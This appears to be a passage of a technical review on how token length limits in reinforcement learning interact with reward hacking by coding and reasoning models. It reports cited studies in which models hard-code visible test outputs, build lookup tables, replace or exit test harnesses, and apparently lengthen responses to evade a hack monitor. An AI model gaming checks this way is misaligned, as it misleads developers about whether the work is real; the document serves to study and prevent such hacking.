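| Rejection sampling, three problem sets | 2.0–3.1% | 10.5–14.8% |
| GRPO on easy problems | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| GRPO on mixed problems | 8.7% | 47.5% |
| GRPO on problems the model sometimes solved | 7.6% | 34.8% |
| GRPO rewarded for stating any answer | 1.0% | 10.5% |

In individual GRPO runs that rewarded correctness, between 20% and 55% of responses to unfamiliar problems reached the length limit. A limit that rarely matters on one set of problems can therefore stop half of the responses on a harder set. A developer who chose 4,352 tokens based on the average training problem could miss this if a minority of the problems were much harder. These rates come from evaluation after training, so they don't show how many training rollouts reached the limit.

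Chaudhry's GRPO results complicate the idea, suggested by the *PAEC* runs, that models simply learn to fit the limit. In two of the three settings, the rate of cut-off responses on test problems roughly doubled compared with the untrained model, even though every cut-off response in training had earned zero. Longer reasoning presumably gained more reward by solving problems than it lost by hitting the limit. GRPO also raised test accuracy by 7 to 12 percentage points, and hard problems accounted for more than half of the gain in every setting.

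### Which hacks stay short as tasks grow

If honest solutions get longer as tasks grow and hacks do not, larger tasks should make hacking more attractive. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the tests that combined those features were hidden. The study measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

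The gap grew with the size of the reference program. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But size was only a loose predictor ($R^2 = 0.21$).

This is weak evidence that hacks become shorter relative to honest solutions as tasks get larger. Zhao and colleagues counted lines in a reference program, not tokens in the agents' responses, and they did not train the agents on the tasks. Deliberate exploits were also rare. More often, an agent produced what counts here as a flawed honest solution, with features that worked separately but failed together. For example, a database could join tables and group rows but not do both in one query.

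In one of the rare exploits, the hack was shorter than an honest solution from the same run. An agent asked to write a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. It had earlier written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines.

| | Lines of code | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 2,900 | 97% | 0% |
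| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% |

The search procedure around the agent kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests. The hack was a little over a third as long as the honest program, but it was still long, at 2,900 lines. A lookup table grows with the number and size of the outputs it stores, so adding tests can make this kind of hack longer as well as harder. An agent can avoid typing the table by writing a script to generate it, and then the number of lines is a poor guide to the number of tokens.

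A program that opens the test file and reads the expected answers stays the same length however many tests there are. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) made this possible by placing the visible tests in the agent's working directory alongside hard programming problems. The paper's definition of hard-coding includes reading this file. On 145 problems with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code used hard-coding on 2.1%, OpenAI's Codex on 0.7% and Google's Gemini CLI on none. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the stated rules, the rates were between 22% and 44%.

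When Claude Code hard-coded answers on the sound problems, it covered only a few of the tests and often went on to attempt a real solution. A rollout with both a hack and an honest attempt may be longer than one with either alone.

Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of the sound problems. Some of these searched exhaustively on small inputs and returned a fixed output for large ones. Writing such a program takes some understanding of the problem, so it probably saves less reasoning than copying an answer.

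A direct test of whether hacks are shorter than honest solutions would compare token counts for both kinds of rollout by the same model on the same problems. The length curves from Wang and colleagues come closest, but they compare whole models under very tight limits. On the present evidence, hacks are shorter when they require almost no work on the problem, such as copying a visible answer, including a keyword that the verifier accepts or reading the test file, provided that the model takes the shortcut early. This is less true of large lookup tables, and it is not true of a hack added to a complete attempt, like the minus sign. Nor is it true when the model hard-codes after a long honest effort, because the rollout is already about as long as the solution it replaces.

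## What models do as they approach the limit

The calculations so far treat each rollout as either an honest solution or a hack from the start. But a model can start on an honest solution, run low on tokens before finding one, and hard-code the visible examples before it reaches the limit.

### Rushed endings

*X-Coder* describes responses in which the model, close to its limit of about 32,000 tokens, shortened its reasoning and rushed out an answer. In others, it ran out of tokens before finishing a program. Sometimes it stopped reasoning about the problem and tried to recall an accepted solution in another programming language.

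In one response, the model abandoned its approach to a counting problem, wrote that "given the time" it would output a solution "for the sample", and restated the two expected outputs from the prompt. This plan was close to a reward hack, but the model didn't hard-code the outputs. Instead, it began a Python program that it described as a known accepted submission, switched to a C++ version, and reached the length limit before finishing it.

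A model normally has no counter of its remaining tokens, so it may have copied the phrase "given the time" from the stronger models whose responses it was trained to imitate. But models can learn to stop at a certain length. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that reached its maximum of 40,960 tokens on 60% of its attempts at a coding benchmark. The developers inserted an end-of-reasoning marker at 30,000 tokens in the model's own responses, then trained it only on producing that marker, using imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The report describes the result as essentially a counting behaviour.

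The 60 hacks that the *X-Coder* researchers found in 700 responses, nearly all of them hard-coded sample cases, may include some last-minute attempts.

But the count isn't broken down by length, so it doesn't show whether the hacks came near the limit or after a few hundred tokens. There is also no matching count from before reinforcement learning. *X-Coder* does report that attempts to game edge cases for partial reward appeared late in that training.

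The paper's failure categories give some indirect evidence. The table shows the average number of responses in each category per run on 268 problems.

| Failure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 21.9 | 11.8 |
| Incomplete program, syntax error or wrong function signature | 0 | 10.3 |
| Wrong output | 69.6 | 67.9 |

All the responses without a program had run past the limit. Their number fell by about ten, while the number of broken programs rose by about the same amount. The model may have learned to write some code before reaching the limit, although the figures don't show whether the same problems account for both changes. A hard-coded program would usually count as a wrong output, and that category shrank slightly. So there is no sign that hard-coding replaced many of the missing programs, unless other wrong programs became correct at the same time.

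### When giving up earns more

Suppose a verifier runs 20 tests, two of which appear as examples in the prompt, and the reward is the share of tests passed. A model close to the length limit can hard-code the two examples and get a reward of 0.1. If it keeps working, it has an 8% chance of finishing a correct program and otherwise reaches the limit with no reward, so its average reward is 0.08, slightly less than it would get by giving up and hard-coding the examples.

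In general, if the prompt shows $v$ of the $n$ tests and the chance of finishing correctly is $f$, giving up earns more when

$$\frac{v}{n} > f.$$

If a program earns reward only when it passes every test, hard-coding two examples earns nothing, so continuing is better however small the chance of success.

The model could also work until just before the limit and hard-code the examples only if it still had no solution. When the reward is the share of tests passed, this earns $0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.1 = 0.172$, more than either alternative. Using the hack as a last resort is therefore best, but it requires the model to judge fairly well how close it is to the limit.

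The reward in *X-Coder* makes a last-resort answer much more valuable. A response gets −2 if it contains no code or the code doesn't compile, 0 if the program compiles but passes no tests, and otherwise five times the share of tests passed.

| Strategy | Share of tests | All tests must pass | *X-Coder*'s reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-code the examples now | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Continue to the limit | 0.08 | 0.08 | −1.44 |
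| Continue, then hard-code if unfinished | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.86 |

If the reward is simply the share of tests passed, continuing to the limit is better than giving up when the chance of finishing exceeds 10%. With the −2 penalty, that chance has to exceed 36%. It would have to exceed 29% even if the verifier ran none of the examples, because a useless program that compiles scores two points more than no program. A hack can therefore be worth submitting even if it fails every test, as 59 of the 60 did.

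The penalty encourages any submission, honest or not. A slow but general program that passes the six smallest tests would earn 0.3 under the plain share, three times as much as hard-coding two examples. The calculation also assumes that continuing leads to either a perfect program or nothing. An additional 10% chance of finishing a program that passes half the tests would raise the value of continuing from 0.08 to 0.13, and giving up would no longer have the higher expected reward.

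Even a reward of 0.1 can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier group of eight with seven cut-off attempts, a hard-coded response that earns 0.1 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had passed every test. If one of the other seven had instead finished and passed all 20 tests, the baseline would rise to about 0.14 and the hard-coded response would get −0.11. Training therefore reinforces last-resort hard-coding most on problems where no other rollout does better.

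Because GRPO gives every token the same advantage, it also reinforces the long honest reasoning before the hack. So a late hack, unlike one that starts early, doesn't teach the model to write less. The reward doesn't favour giving up earlier than necessary either, because hard-coding earns the same 0.1 after 5,000 tokens as after 30,000, and stopping early loses the chance of a real solution. A model that misjudges how many tokens it has left may still learn to give up early to be safe.

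### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Requiring a program to pass every test removes the reward for hard-coding a few examples, but it also removes information about which failing programs are better. Suppose eight honest programs for a hard problem pass between 3 and 15 of the 20 tests. With all-or-nothing reward, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from the group, whereas partial credit reinforces the better programs. *X-Coder* cites this denser feedback, and the faster learning that results, as the reason for using partial credit.

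A designer can get most of both benefits by giving partial credit only for tests hidden from the model. Hard-coding the visible examples then gets no credit, but a genuine attempt that handles some of the hidden cases still gets more than one that handles none.

In *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise programs over several turns, with up to 6,144 tokens per response. The models received feedback from the four easiest tests, and their reward depended largely on the remaining tests, which were hidden. The researchers also inserted incorrect test results to see how models respond to bad feedback. Models sometimes abandoned a correct program and hard-coded the wrong input and output. In one example, the revised program satisfied the false test but passed only one of 16 hidden tests.

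Both open-weight and proprietary models resorted to hard-coding, and Chen and colleagues suspect that earlier reinforcement learning is partly responsible. Scoring on hidden tests removes the reward for hard-coding, but a model may have already learned to do it. Adding examples with incorrect feedback to the training data reduced the problem.

### Forcing an answer at the limit

The trainer can also avoid most cut-offs by inserting an end-of-reasoning marker when the reasoning reaches its limit, then giving the model a small extra allowance to write an answer. TRACE does the same to detect hacks, but during training the verifier grades the forced answer to set the reward.

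*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that reason about images and text, explains that its developers forced an answer at the length limit because giving zero to valid but unfinished reasoning wastes computation and adds noise to training. A forced answer lets the verifier reward at least some of that work.

If a share $t$ of honest attempts reach the limit and their forced answers pass with probability $g$, honest work earns

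$$q(1-t) + gt,$$

where $q$ is again the pass rate of attempts that finish by themselves. In the main example from earlier, honest work now earns $0.3 + 0.5g$ instead of 0.3, so it earns more than the hack's 0.4 if over 20% of forced answers pass.

Some forced answers pass because the model had solved the problem, or nearly so, and others because it guessed correctly. The verifier rewards both equally. A blind guess almost never passes on a mathematics problem whose answer could be any integer, but it passes 25% of the time on a question with four options. Those lucky guesses alone would raise the average reward for honest work to 0.425 in the example. But the same rule would also give an average reward of 0.25, instead of zero, to a model that makes no progress before it is interrupted. GRPO would then reinforce all of that model's reasoning whenever the guess was right.

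The GLM developers rewrote multiple-choice questions as fill-in-the-blank questions to remove the noise from guessing. This also helps prevent lucky guesses from being rewarded when a model is interrupted and forced to answer, although the verifier must also reject vague answers. In pilot runs, a model answered a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some language-model judges accepted this kind of answer. Such an answer needs no reasoning, so a model could give it whenever it is interrupted.

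The number of tokens allowed for the answer matters more for code. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) used forced answers as a baseline when testing trained models. It inserted the beginning of a boxed final answer and allowed only 10 more tokens, so that the model couldn't resume reasoning. Ten tokens are enough for most numerical answers but not for a program, and the study didn't use this method in its coding benchmarks.

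A larger token allowance lets the model keep reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) found that interrupting a model early on hard mathematics and programming tasks often made its final answer longer, sometimes ten times longer than after complete reasoning. Earlier interruptions also led to lower accuracy. In *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model prompted for its final answer sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence. Chen and colleagues saw untuned models continue their reasoning in code comments and never complete the program.

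The answer allowance is a second length limit. Like the first, it can favour hard-coding, because two stored outputs fit into almost any allowance. If the verifier gives partial credit for visible examples, forced answers also make the last-resort hack easier, because the model no longer has to detect when the limit is near. But the model also has less reason to give up early, because it will get a chance to answer anyway. If the verifier gives no credit for visible examples, hard-coding them after an interruption earns no reward, and forced answers mainly help honest attempts.

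### What the training reports compared

The GLM report says that forced answers encourage the model to give an appropriate answer after any amount of reasoning, but it offers no comparison figures to support this. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training choices in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their recipe, ScaleRL, interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with the words "Okay, time is up. Let me stop thinking and formulate a final answer now." The model then has about 2,000 tokens for its solution. The random timing is meant to help the model cope with different reasoning lengths, and it also makes the interruption harder to anticipate.

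Khatri and colleagues replaced the interruptions with a length penalty in an otherwise identical run of 16,000 GPU-hours. The penalty didn't improve performance, and the two versions' predicted final pass rates differed by no more than the margin of error, 0.02. This suggests that the two methods are about equally good for accuracy. But the study didn't compare interruptions with scoring cut-off responses as failures, or measure hacking. Most of its runs used mathematics problems, where guessing rarely succeeds, and only one combined mathematics with code.

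Interruptions also didn't eliminate cut-offs. The study's initial recipe used interruptions too, but it became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses still exceeded the total limit. With the final recipe, the cut-off rate of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. A larger model's rate stayed below 2%, which Khatri and colleagues attribute partly to the model's better ability to follow the instruction to stop.

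*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) instead uses forced answers to teach the model to stop once it has enough information. The method deliberately cuts some rollouts short and has the model complete them with an answer. The reward also favours shorter correct responses.

Cut-offs can distort a comparison of training methods even when every response gets an answer. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) tested small models with a reasoning limit of 2,048 tokens and added an answer marker whenever they reached it. On one set of questions, 41.9% of responses from a model trained with the paper's new method reached the limit, compared with 35.5% for a version of GRPO. On another, the rates were 25.7% and 12.5%. A difference in scores could come from better answers or from fewer cut-offs, so the paper treats its comparison of the two methods with reasoning switched on as descriptive only.

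## Training runs in which models learned to hack or stopped reasoning

Four recent studies trained models until they hacked, but none varied the length limit while keeping everything else fixed, so they provide no direct evidence that a tighter limit causes more hacking. They do show how readily hacking emerges under a single limit, and they identify several other causes.

The earliest study is a December 2025 benchmark that compared ways of suppressing hacking during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used the same kind of loophole in over 300 training runs to learn how to predict when hacking takes over. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced an arithmetic game that a model can win by editing the test. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained models to hack, then tested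 whether the hacks spread to models working with them.

| Study | Models trained | Length limit in tokens | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention benchmark | Qwen3-4B | 1,536 | 79% of responses |
| Deng and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B | 1,536 | Reached half of rollouts at a step that varied widely |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Eight models, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 2,048 | From near 0% to over 96%, depending on the model and its earlier training |
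| Hu and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 14 billion parameters | Not among the listed settings | Almost all passing submissions, when the prompt described the hacks |

### A loophole that the model finds by itself

In the intervention benchmark, Qwen3-4B trained on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, with its reasoning mode switched off. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, and a loophole let the model replace that function with its own version. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of responses. It learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its responses passed only their own version of the test function, and another 14% replaced the function even though they solved the problem. Without the loophole, the same training produced almost no hacking.

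The limit of 1,536 tokens probably had little to do with this. A response cut off in the middle of its program would normally miss both the 3 points for passing and the 0.5 points for a correctly formatted block of code. Nearly all responses got the formatting points, so few can have been cut off. The hack also didn't always save tokens, because a response that solved the problem and replaced the test function had to contain the code for both.

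In one run, hacking coincided with longer responses. A language model monitored the responses for hacks, and their average length grew to over 1,000 tokens, far more than in other runs. The monitor was much less accurate on long responses, so the model being trained may have learned to write longer ones to avoid detection. An imperfect monitor can evidently favour long hacks, unlike a length limit.

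Deng and colleagues kept the limit at 1,536 tokens in all 325 of their runs. They awarded 0.5 points for a program that compiled and 3 more for passing, either honestly or through the loophole. An unfinished program that didn't compile would therefore earn nothing, while a finished one that compiled but gave the wrong answer would earn 0.5 points.

The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks. They varied the model size, the problem order, the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate, and the penalty for drifting away from the original model, but not the length limit. Some of these changes had large effects. Four problem orders that they selected with a simulator delayed the onset by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders.

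More rollouts per problem could make hacking start earlier, probably because they make a rare hack easier to find. If 0.09% of responses contain an attempt at the hack, a group of 16 responses has a 1.4% chance of including at least one attempt, and a group of 64 has a 5.6% chance.

Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other problem orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few honest solutions are available to compete with a hack the model has already found. A tight length limit could have a similar effect by cutting off honest solutions that would have passed. This is only an analogy, since the length limit didn't change in these runs.

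Twenty of the runs used a different loophole, closer to the hard-coding discussed earlier. The prompt showed example tests, and a program could earn full reward by passing those alone. At first, clear hard-coding was much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated. These runs are a poor test of length effects because the prompt asked for "the most minimalist" code.

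Onset also varied a lot between repeated runs. Deng and colleagues ran each of eight recipes ten times and split each recipe's runs into two sets of five. The median onset differed between the two sets by 23.5% on average. An experiment comparing two length limits with only a few runs each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the limit, or miss a real effect.

The researchers recorded the text and label of every rollout and plan to release the dataset. Anyone with it could count how often honest solutions and hacks reached the 1,536-token limit, although that wouldn't show what happens under a different limit.

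### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

In the game Khalifa and colleagues used, the model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can hack by weakening the test or by changing the problem to one it can solve. The reward depends mainly on whether the returned test passes. A response that reached the length limit before finishing both files would normally fail, because it would leave nothing valid to test.

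Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on 15,599 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini that they had kept because the responses passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B still almost never hacked, but reinforcement learning raised their hack rates to peaks of 80% to 90%, and to over 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B had the same fine-tuning, but its hack rate stayed near zero.

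They also removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This time hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems. Both runs had the same length limit, so the limit alone wasn't enough to cause hacking. Including fewer than 200 examples of hacks in the fine-tuning data raised the hacking rate from near zero to almost 100%. The limit could still have affected how fast the hack spread once the model had learned it.

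A further experiment used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Higher shares led to earlier hacking in all three small models tested. In Qwen2.5-3B, hacking levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and around half with the 10% and 20% shares.

The published examples suggest that these hacks save little reasoning. In one, the model tries several combinations of numbers, finds no solution, and only then replaces the test with one that accepts anything. The o4-mini hacks also tended to appear when the model couldn't find a correct answer. The hacks do shorten the final answer, since an honest response has to reproduce the whole test file and a hack needs only a line or two. This might save around 200 tokens out of 2,048, which could matter for responses already close to the limit. But the study plotted only hacking and correct solutions over training, not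 response length.

Hu and colleagues used harder problems, mostly from the upper difficulty levels of programming contests. Their three loopholes were ending the test program early so that it reported success, returning an object that counted as equal to any expected answer, and adding a settings file that changed failures into passes. A pass earned 4 points, but only if the response contained a complete block of reasoning. Formatting earned up to 1 more point, and a response that stopped mid-reasoning would earn only a fraction of that point.

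Here the hack could be far shorter than an honest solution. Gemma-3-12B often submitted only one command, which ended the test program. This difference in length would make a limit matter if honest solutions passed often enough, but they hardly ever did. When the prompt described the hacks, the pass rate under the normal check rose during training, while the pass rate under a stricter check stayed near zero. The hack would therefore probably have earned more reward under any limit. A very low limit could have kept honest solutions from passing, but the difficulty of the tasks seems a more likely reason, because the models were fairly small and the prompt asked them to keep their reasoning brief.

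Knowledge of the loopholes mattered in this study too. In a second version, Hu and colleagues left the hacks out of the prompt but first trained the models on about 49,000 synthetic documents describing them. All four models then learned to hack. In comparison runs without these documents, models rarely produced a submission that passed even the lenient check.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, the length limit almost certainly couldn't have changed whether hacks or correct programs received higher rewards, because the tests were deliberately wrong and a correct program would fail them. Llama-3.3-70B reached a hack rate of about 100% in the runs that learned to hack. Training it first on documents that portrayed hacking as acceptable made it learn to hack faster and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps.

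### Two cases of collapsing reasoning

A limit could also push a model to stop reasoning without making it exploit a faulty test. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) provides the clearest candidate. It trained Qwen3-8B, with a limit of 3,600 tokens, to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. The model gained 3 points for a correct prediction and lost 3 for anything else. It also gained or lost half a point for including or omitting the reasoning markers, and the same for the answer markers.

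Shortly before step 24,000, responses became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. The length then fell to 9 tokens and stayed there, while the reward returned to roughly its earlier level. The model was now writing only the markers and its prediction.

Cut-offs would explain this sequence well. A finished response with accuracy $a$ earns $6a - 2$ on average, so reasoning that leads to 75% accuracy earns 2.5. A response cut off before its answer earns at most −3. If a share $t$ of the long responses reach the limit, their average reward is therefore at most

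$$2.5(1-t) - 3t = 2.5 - 5.5t.$$

An immediate random guess earns a reward of 1. Once the limit cuts off more than about 27% of long responses, random guessing earns more than reasoning that is right 75% of the time. The model could do much better than random guessing, so the real threshold would have been lower.

In early experiments with reinforcement learning alone, Mule and colleagues also saw incomplete reasoning, which cut-offs would produce. But they report average lengths and rewards, not cut-off rates, and the reward could have dropped because the long responses had degenerated into useless text. Two comparison runs weaken the case that the length limit was the main cause. A model first trained on examples of reasoning kept reasoning coherently under the same algorithm. Another model with the same initial training, but a different variant of GRPO, gradually shortened its reasoning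 to superficial justifications.

The model also had little to gain from reasoning on this task. On the main test set, a model trained to give only a prediction got 77.1% of pairs right in both orders, compared with 71.4% for the two versions that learned from reasoning examples first. If reasoning doesn't improve the answer, even occasional cut-offs make it worse than answering directly. When Mule and colleagues penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its prediction.

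The second case is less well documented. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about audio recordings. Under plain GRPO, which rewards only the answer and its format, such a model can choose the right option without valid reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore added a reward for reasoning quality. They report that the length of the reasoning then settled without a "degenerate collapse" or unbounded growth.

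Reasoning could collapse here even without a length limit. Yu and colleagues point out that a model can answer some of these questions just by hearing the recording correctly, and that further reasoning on them can introduce errors. On those questions, short answers would earn at least as much reward as long ones, even if no response were cut off. Their method deducted reward for longer reasoning but still prevented a collapse, presumably because it rewarded good reasoning separately. How much reasoning increases the model's reward seems to matter at least as much as the pressure to be brief.

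### Penalizing hacks or dropping them

The intervention benchmark also compared two ways of treating responses that a monitor flags as hacks, which were removing the reward for passing and dropping the response from the update so that training neither reinforces nor discourages it. The monitors were a perfect monitor, versions of it with artificial errors, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, and another language model that read the response. Each combination of monitor and treatment had three runs.

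| Monitor | Flagged responses penalized | Flagged responses dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Activation classifier, about 80% accurate when used for penalties | 0% hacking | One run learned to hack |
| Language model, about 50% accurate | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Penalties were more reliable overall than dropping samples from the update, with hacking rising above 20% in one run with penalties and four with dropping. Even when the perfect monitor removed every successful hack from the update, attempts to replace the test function slowly became more common, because the monitor didn't flag the many attempts that accompanied correct solutions. Penalties apparently discouraged this related behaviour as well.

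Penalties also discourage good responses that the monitor flags by mistake. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained by dropping flagged responses scored 2.3 percentage points higher on coding than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). But if the monitor flags too many responses, the few hacks it misses can have a large influence on the update, as happened in one run where dropping removed over half of the responses.

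The one failure with penalties involved a monitor that was 90% accurate. Hacks that it caught earned only the 0.5 points for formatting, and those that it missed earned 3.5, so a hack earned on average

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

A failed honest solution earned 0.5. If honest solutions passed with probability $q$, they earned $0.5 + 3q$ on average. The hack therefore still earned more on any problem that the model solved less than 10% of the time. Cut-offs could increase the number of such problems by lowering the honest pass rate, without changing the monitor's accuracy.

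Trainers face the same choice with cut-off responses, which they can either score as failures or leave out of the loss (overlong filtering). The trainer always knows whether a response reached the limit, but reaching it is a poor sign of bad reasoning, so penalizing it is a bit like penalizing whatever an inaccurate monitor flags. The benchmark results suggest that dropping cut-off responses would preserve more useful behaviour than penalizing them, but would do less to stop rambling. This is an extrapolation, because the benchmark dropped only responses flagged as hacks.

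### Measuring the bias in a run

A developer can check for the bias without waiting for a controlled experiment by measuring the cut-off rate and average reward separately for honest solutions and hacks. The overall cut-off rate can't show whether the limit favours hacks. If 90% of rollouts are honest and half of those are cut off, but no hacks are, the overall rate is 45%. It would also be 45% if the limit cut off 45% of each kind.

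To separate the two kinds, the developer can score finished responses with two verifiers. The lenient one is the check that sets the reward, and the strict one is harder to exploit. Suppose that a batch of 1,000 rollouts gives these results:

| | Honest solutions | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 900 | 100 |
| Cut off | 450 | 0 |
| Pass the lenient verifier | 270 | 40 |
| Pass the strict verifier | 260 | 0 |

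Overall, the lenient verifier passes 31% of responses and the strict verifier passes 26%. The 50 responses that pass only the lenient verifier include 40 hacks and 10 honest programs with errors. A widening gap during training is therefore a useful warning, but someone still has to inspect the responses. Hu and colleagues counted a response as a hack only if it passed the lenient check, failed the strict one, and contained code for a known exploit. They examined 400 of the responses that met these criteria, and all were hacks. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model to distinguish hard-coding from ordinary mistakes on other coding problems, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

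The strict verifier needs new test inputs as well as better protection. Hu and colleagues ran the submitted function in a separate process and compared its outputs as text, which blocked their three loopholes. But they used the same inputs as the lenient check, and two of the models passed by hard-coding the expected outputs, which hidden inputs would have caught.

Labels can also be too narrow. For their hard-coding loophole, Deng and colleagues counted a response as a hack only if it passed every visible example and failed every hidden test. This rule avoids labeling a partly correct program as a hack, but it would miss the hard-coded sorting function from earlier if any hidden input were already sorted. TRACE could help find hacks that aren't obvious from the written reasoning.

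Cut-off responses are harder to label, because a model that is working honestly when it reaches the limit might have hacked a few hundred tokens later. The developer can let a random sample of these responses continue under a much higher limit, then score and label the results. By the earlier calculation, the limit reversed the order of the rewards in this example only if more than 20% of the cut-off honest solutions pass when they continue.

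These comparisons should use the same problems for both kinds of response. A model may hack mostly on hard problems, so pooling hard and easy problems can hide or exaggerate the effect of the length limit.

The developer can also measure the length limit's effect on the update itself by continuing every cut-off response in a sample of groups, rescoring each group, and recomputing the advantages, as in the earlier group of eight. The average change in the hacks' advantages over many groups estimates how much the limit is adding to the reinforcement of hacks at that point in training. This estimate is most informative before hacking becomes common, because later the model may produce too few honest solutions to compare.

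## Leaving cut-off responses out of the update

A trainer who doesn't want to penalize unfinished reasoning can leave cut-off responses out of the loss, the quantity that each update to the model reduces. *DAPO* introduced this technique as overlong filtering and argued that the usual penalty can punish sound reasoning just for being long, which may confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid.

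*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the masked loss for a group of $G$ responses, which in slightly shortened form is

$$L = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i\,|o_i|}.$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the usual GRPO term for its token $t$, which depends on the response's advantage. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the model ended the response itself and 0 if the length limit stopped it. A cut-off response therefore adds nothing to the update, whatever its advantage.

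The mask also excludes from the update cut-off responses that passed because the model had already given its answer. Ordinary scoring would reinforce everything in them, including the text after the answer.

### Whether cut-off responses count in the baseline

After masking the cut-off responses, the trainer can compute the advantages of the remaining responses using a baseline that includes the zero rewards of the cut-off ones (a full-group baseline) or one that leaves them out (a finished-only baseline).

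In the main example, 90% of rollouts are honest solutions and 10% are hacks. The limit cuts off half of the honest solutions, and 60% of those that finish pass. All the hacks finish, and 40% pass. The table shows the average advantage per attempt before division by the standard deviation, with each filtered response counted as zero.

| Treatment of cut-off responses | Baseline | Honest solutions | Hacks |
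|---|---|---|---|
| Scored as failures | 0.31 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Filtered, full-group baseline | 0.31 | +0.145 | +0.09 |
| Filtered, finished-only baseline | 0.56 | +0.02 | −0.16 |
| No length limit | 0.58 | +0.02 | −0.18 |

With a full-group baseline, the honest solutions that finish have an average advantage of $0.6 - 0.31 = 0.29$. Only half of the honest attempts finish, so the average per attempt is 0.145. Nothing changes for the hacks, which training still reinforces because the zeros from the cut-off responses keep the baseline low. But training now reinforces honest work more.

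When the baseline is computed only from finished responses, 1,000 rollouts leave 450 honest solutions and 100 hacks. Of these 550 responses, 310 pass, so the baseline rises to $310/550 \approx 0.56$. This is above the hacks' pass rate, so training discourages hacks on average. The result is almost the same as with no length limit.

The two baselines also differ in how successful a hack must be to gain on honest work. When cut-off responses count as failures, a hack in this example needs a pass rate above 0.3. Filtering with a full-group baseline $b$ spares a share $t$ of honest attempts a penalty of $b$ each, so the condition becomes

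$$p > q(1-t) + tb,$$

which works out at about 0.46. A finished-only baseline always lies between the pass rates of the two kinds of finished response, so the hack gains only if $p > q$, or 0.6 here.

These figures assume that the honest solutions that finish are typical of all honest solutions. If every cut-off solution would have failed anyway, honest solutions would earn only 0.3 without a limit, less than the hack, yet filtering would still favour them. Filtering can therefore overcorrect. This error doesn't encourage hard-coding, but it makes honest solutions look more successful than they are, because attempts that would have failed are left out of the count.

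### When only the hack finishes

The choice of baseline matters most in the group of eight where the limit cuts off seven honest solutions and the eighth response is a hack that passes. With a full-group baseline, the hack keeps its advantage of +2.65 and the advantage of each cut-off response goes from −0.38 to zero, so the update only reinforces the hack. With a finished-only baseline, the hack is compared only with itself, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

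Leaving cut-off responses out of the update removes the penalty on long honest solutions but doesn't reward them. On the hardest problems, where no honest solution finishes within the length limit, the remaining responses may all be hacks.

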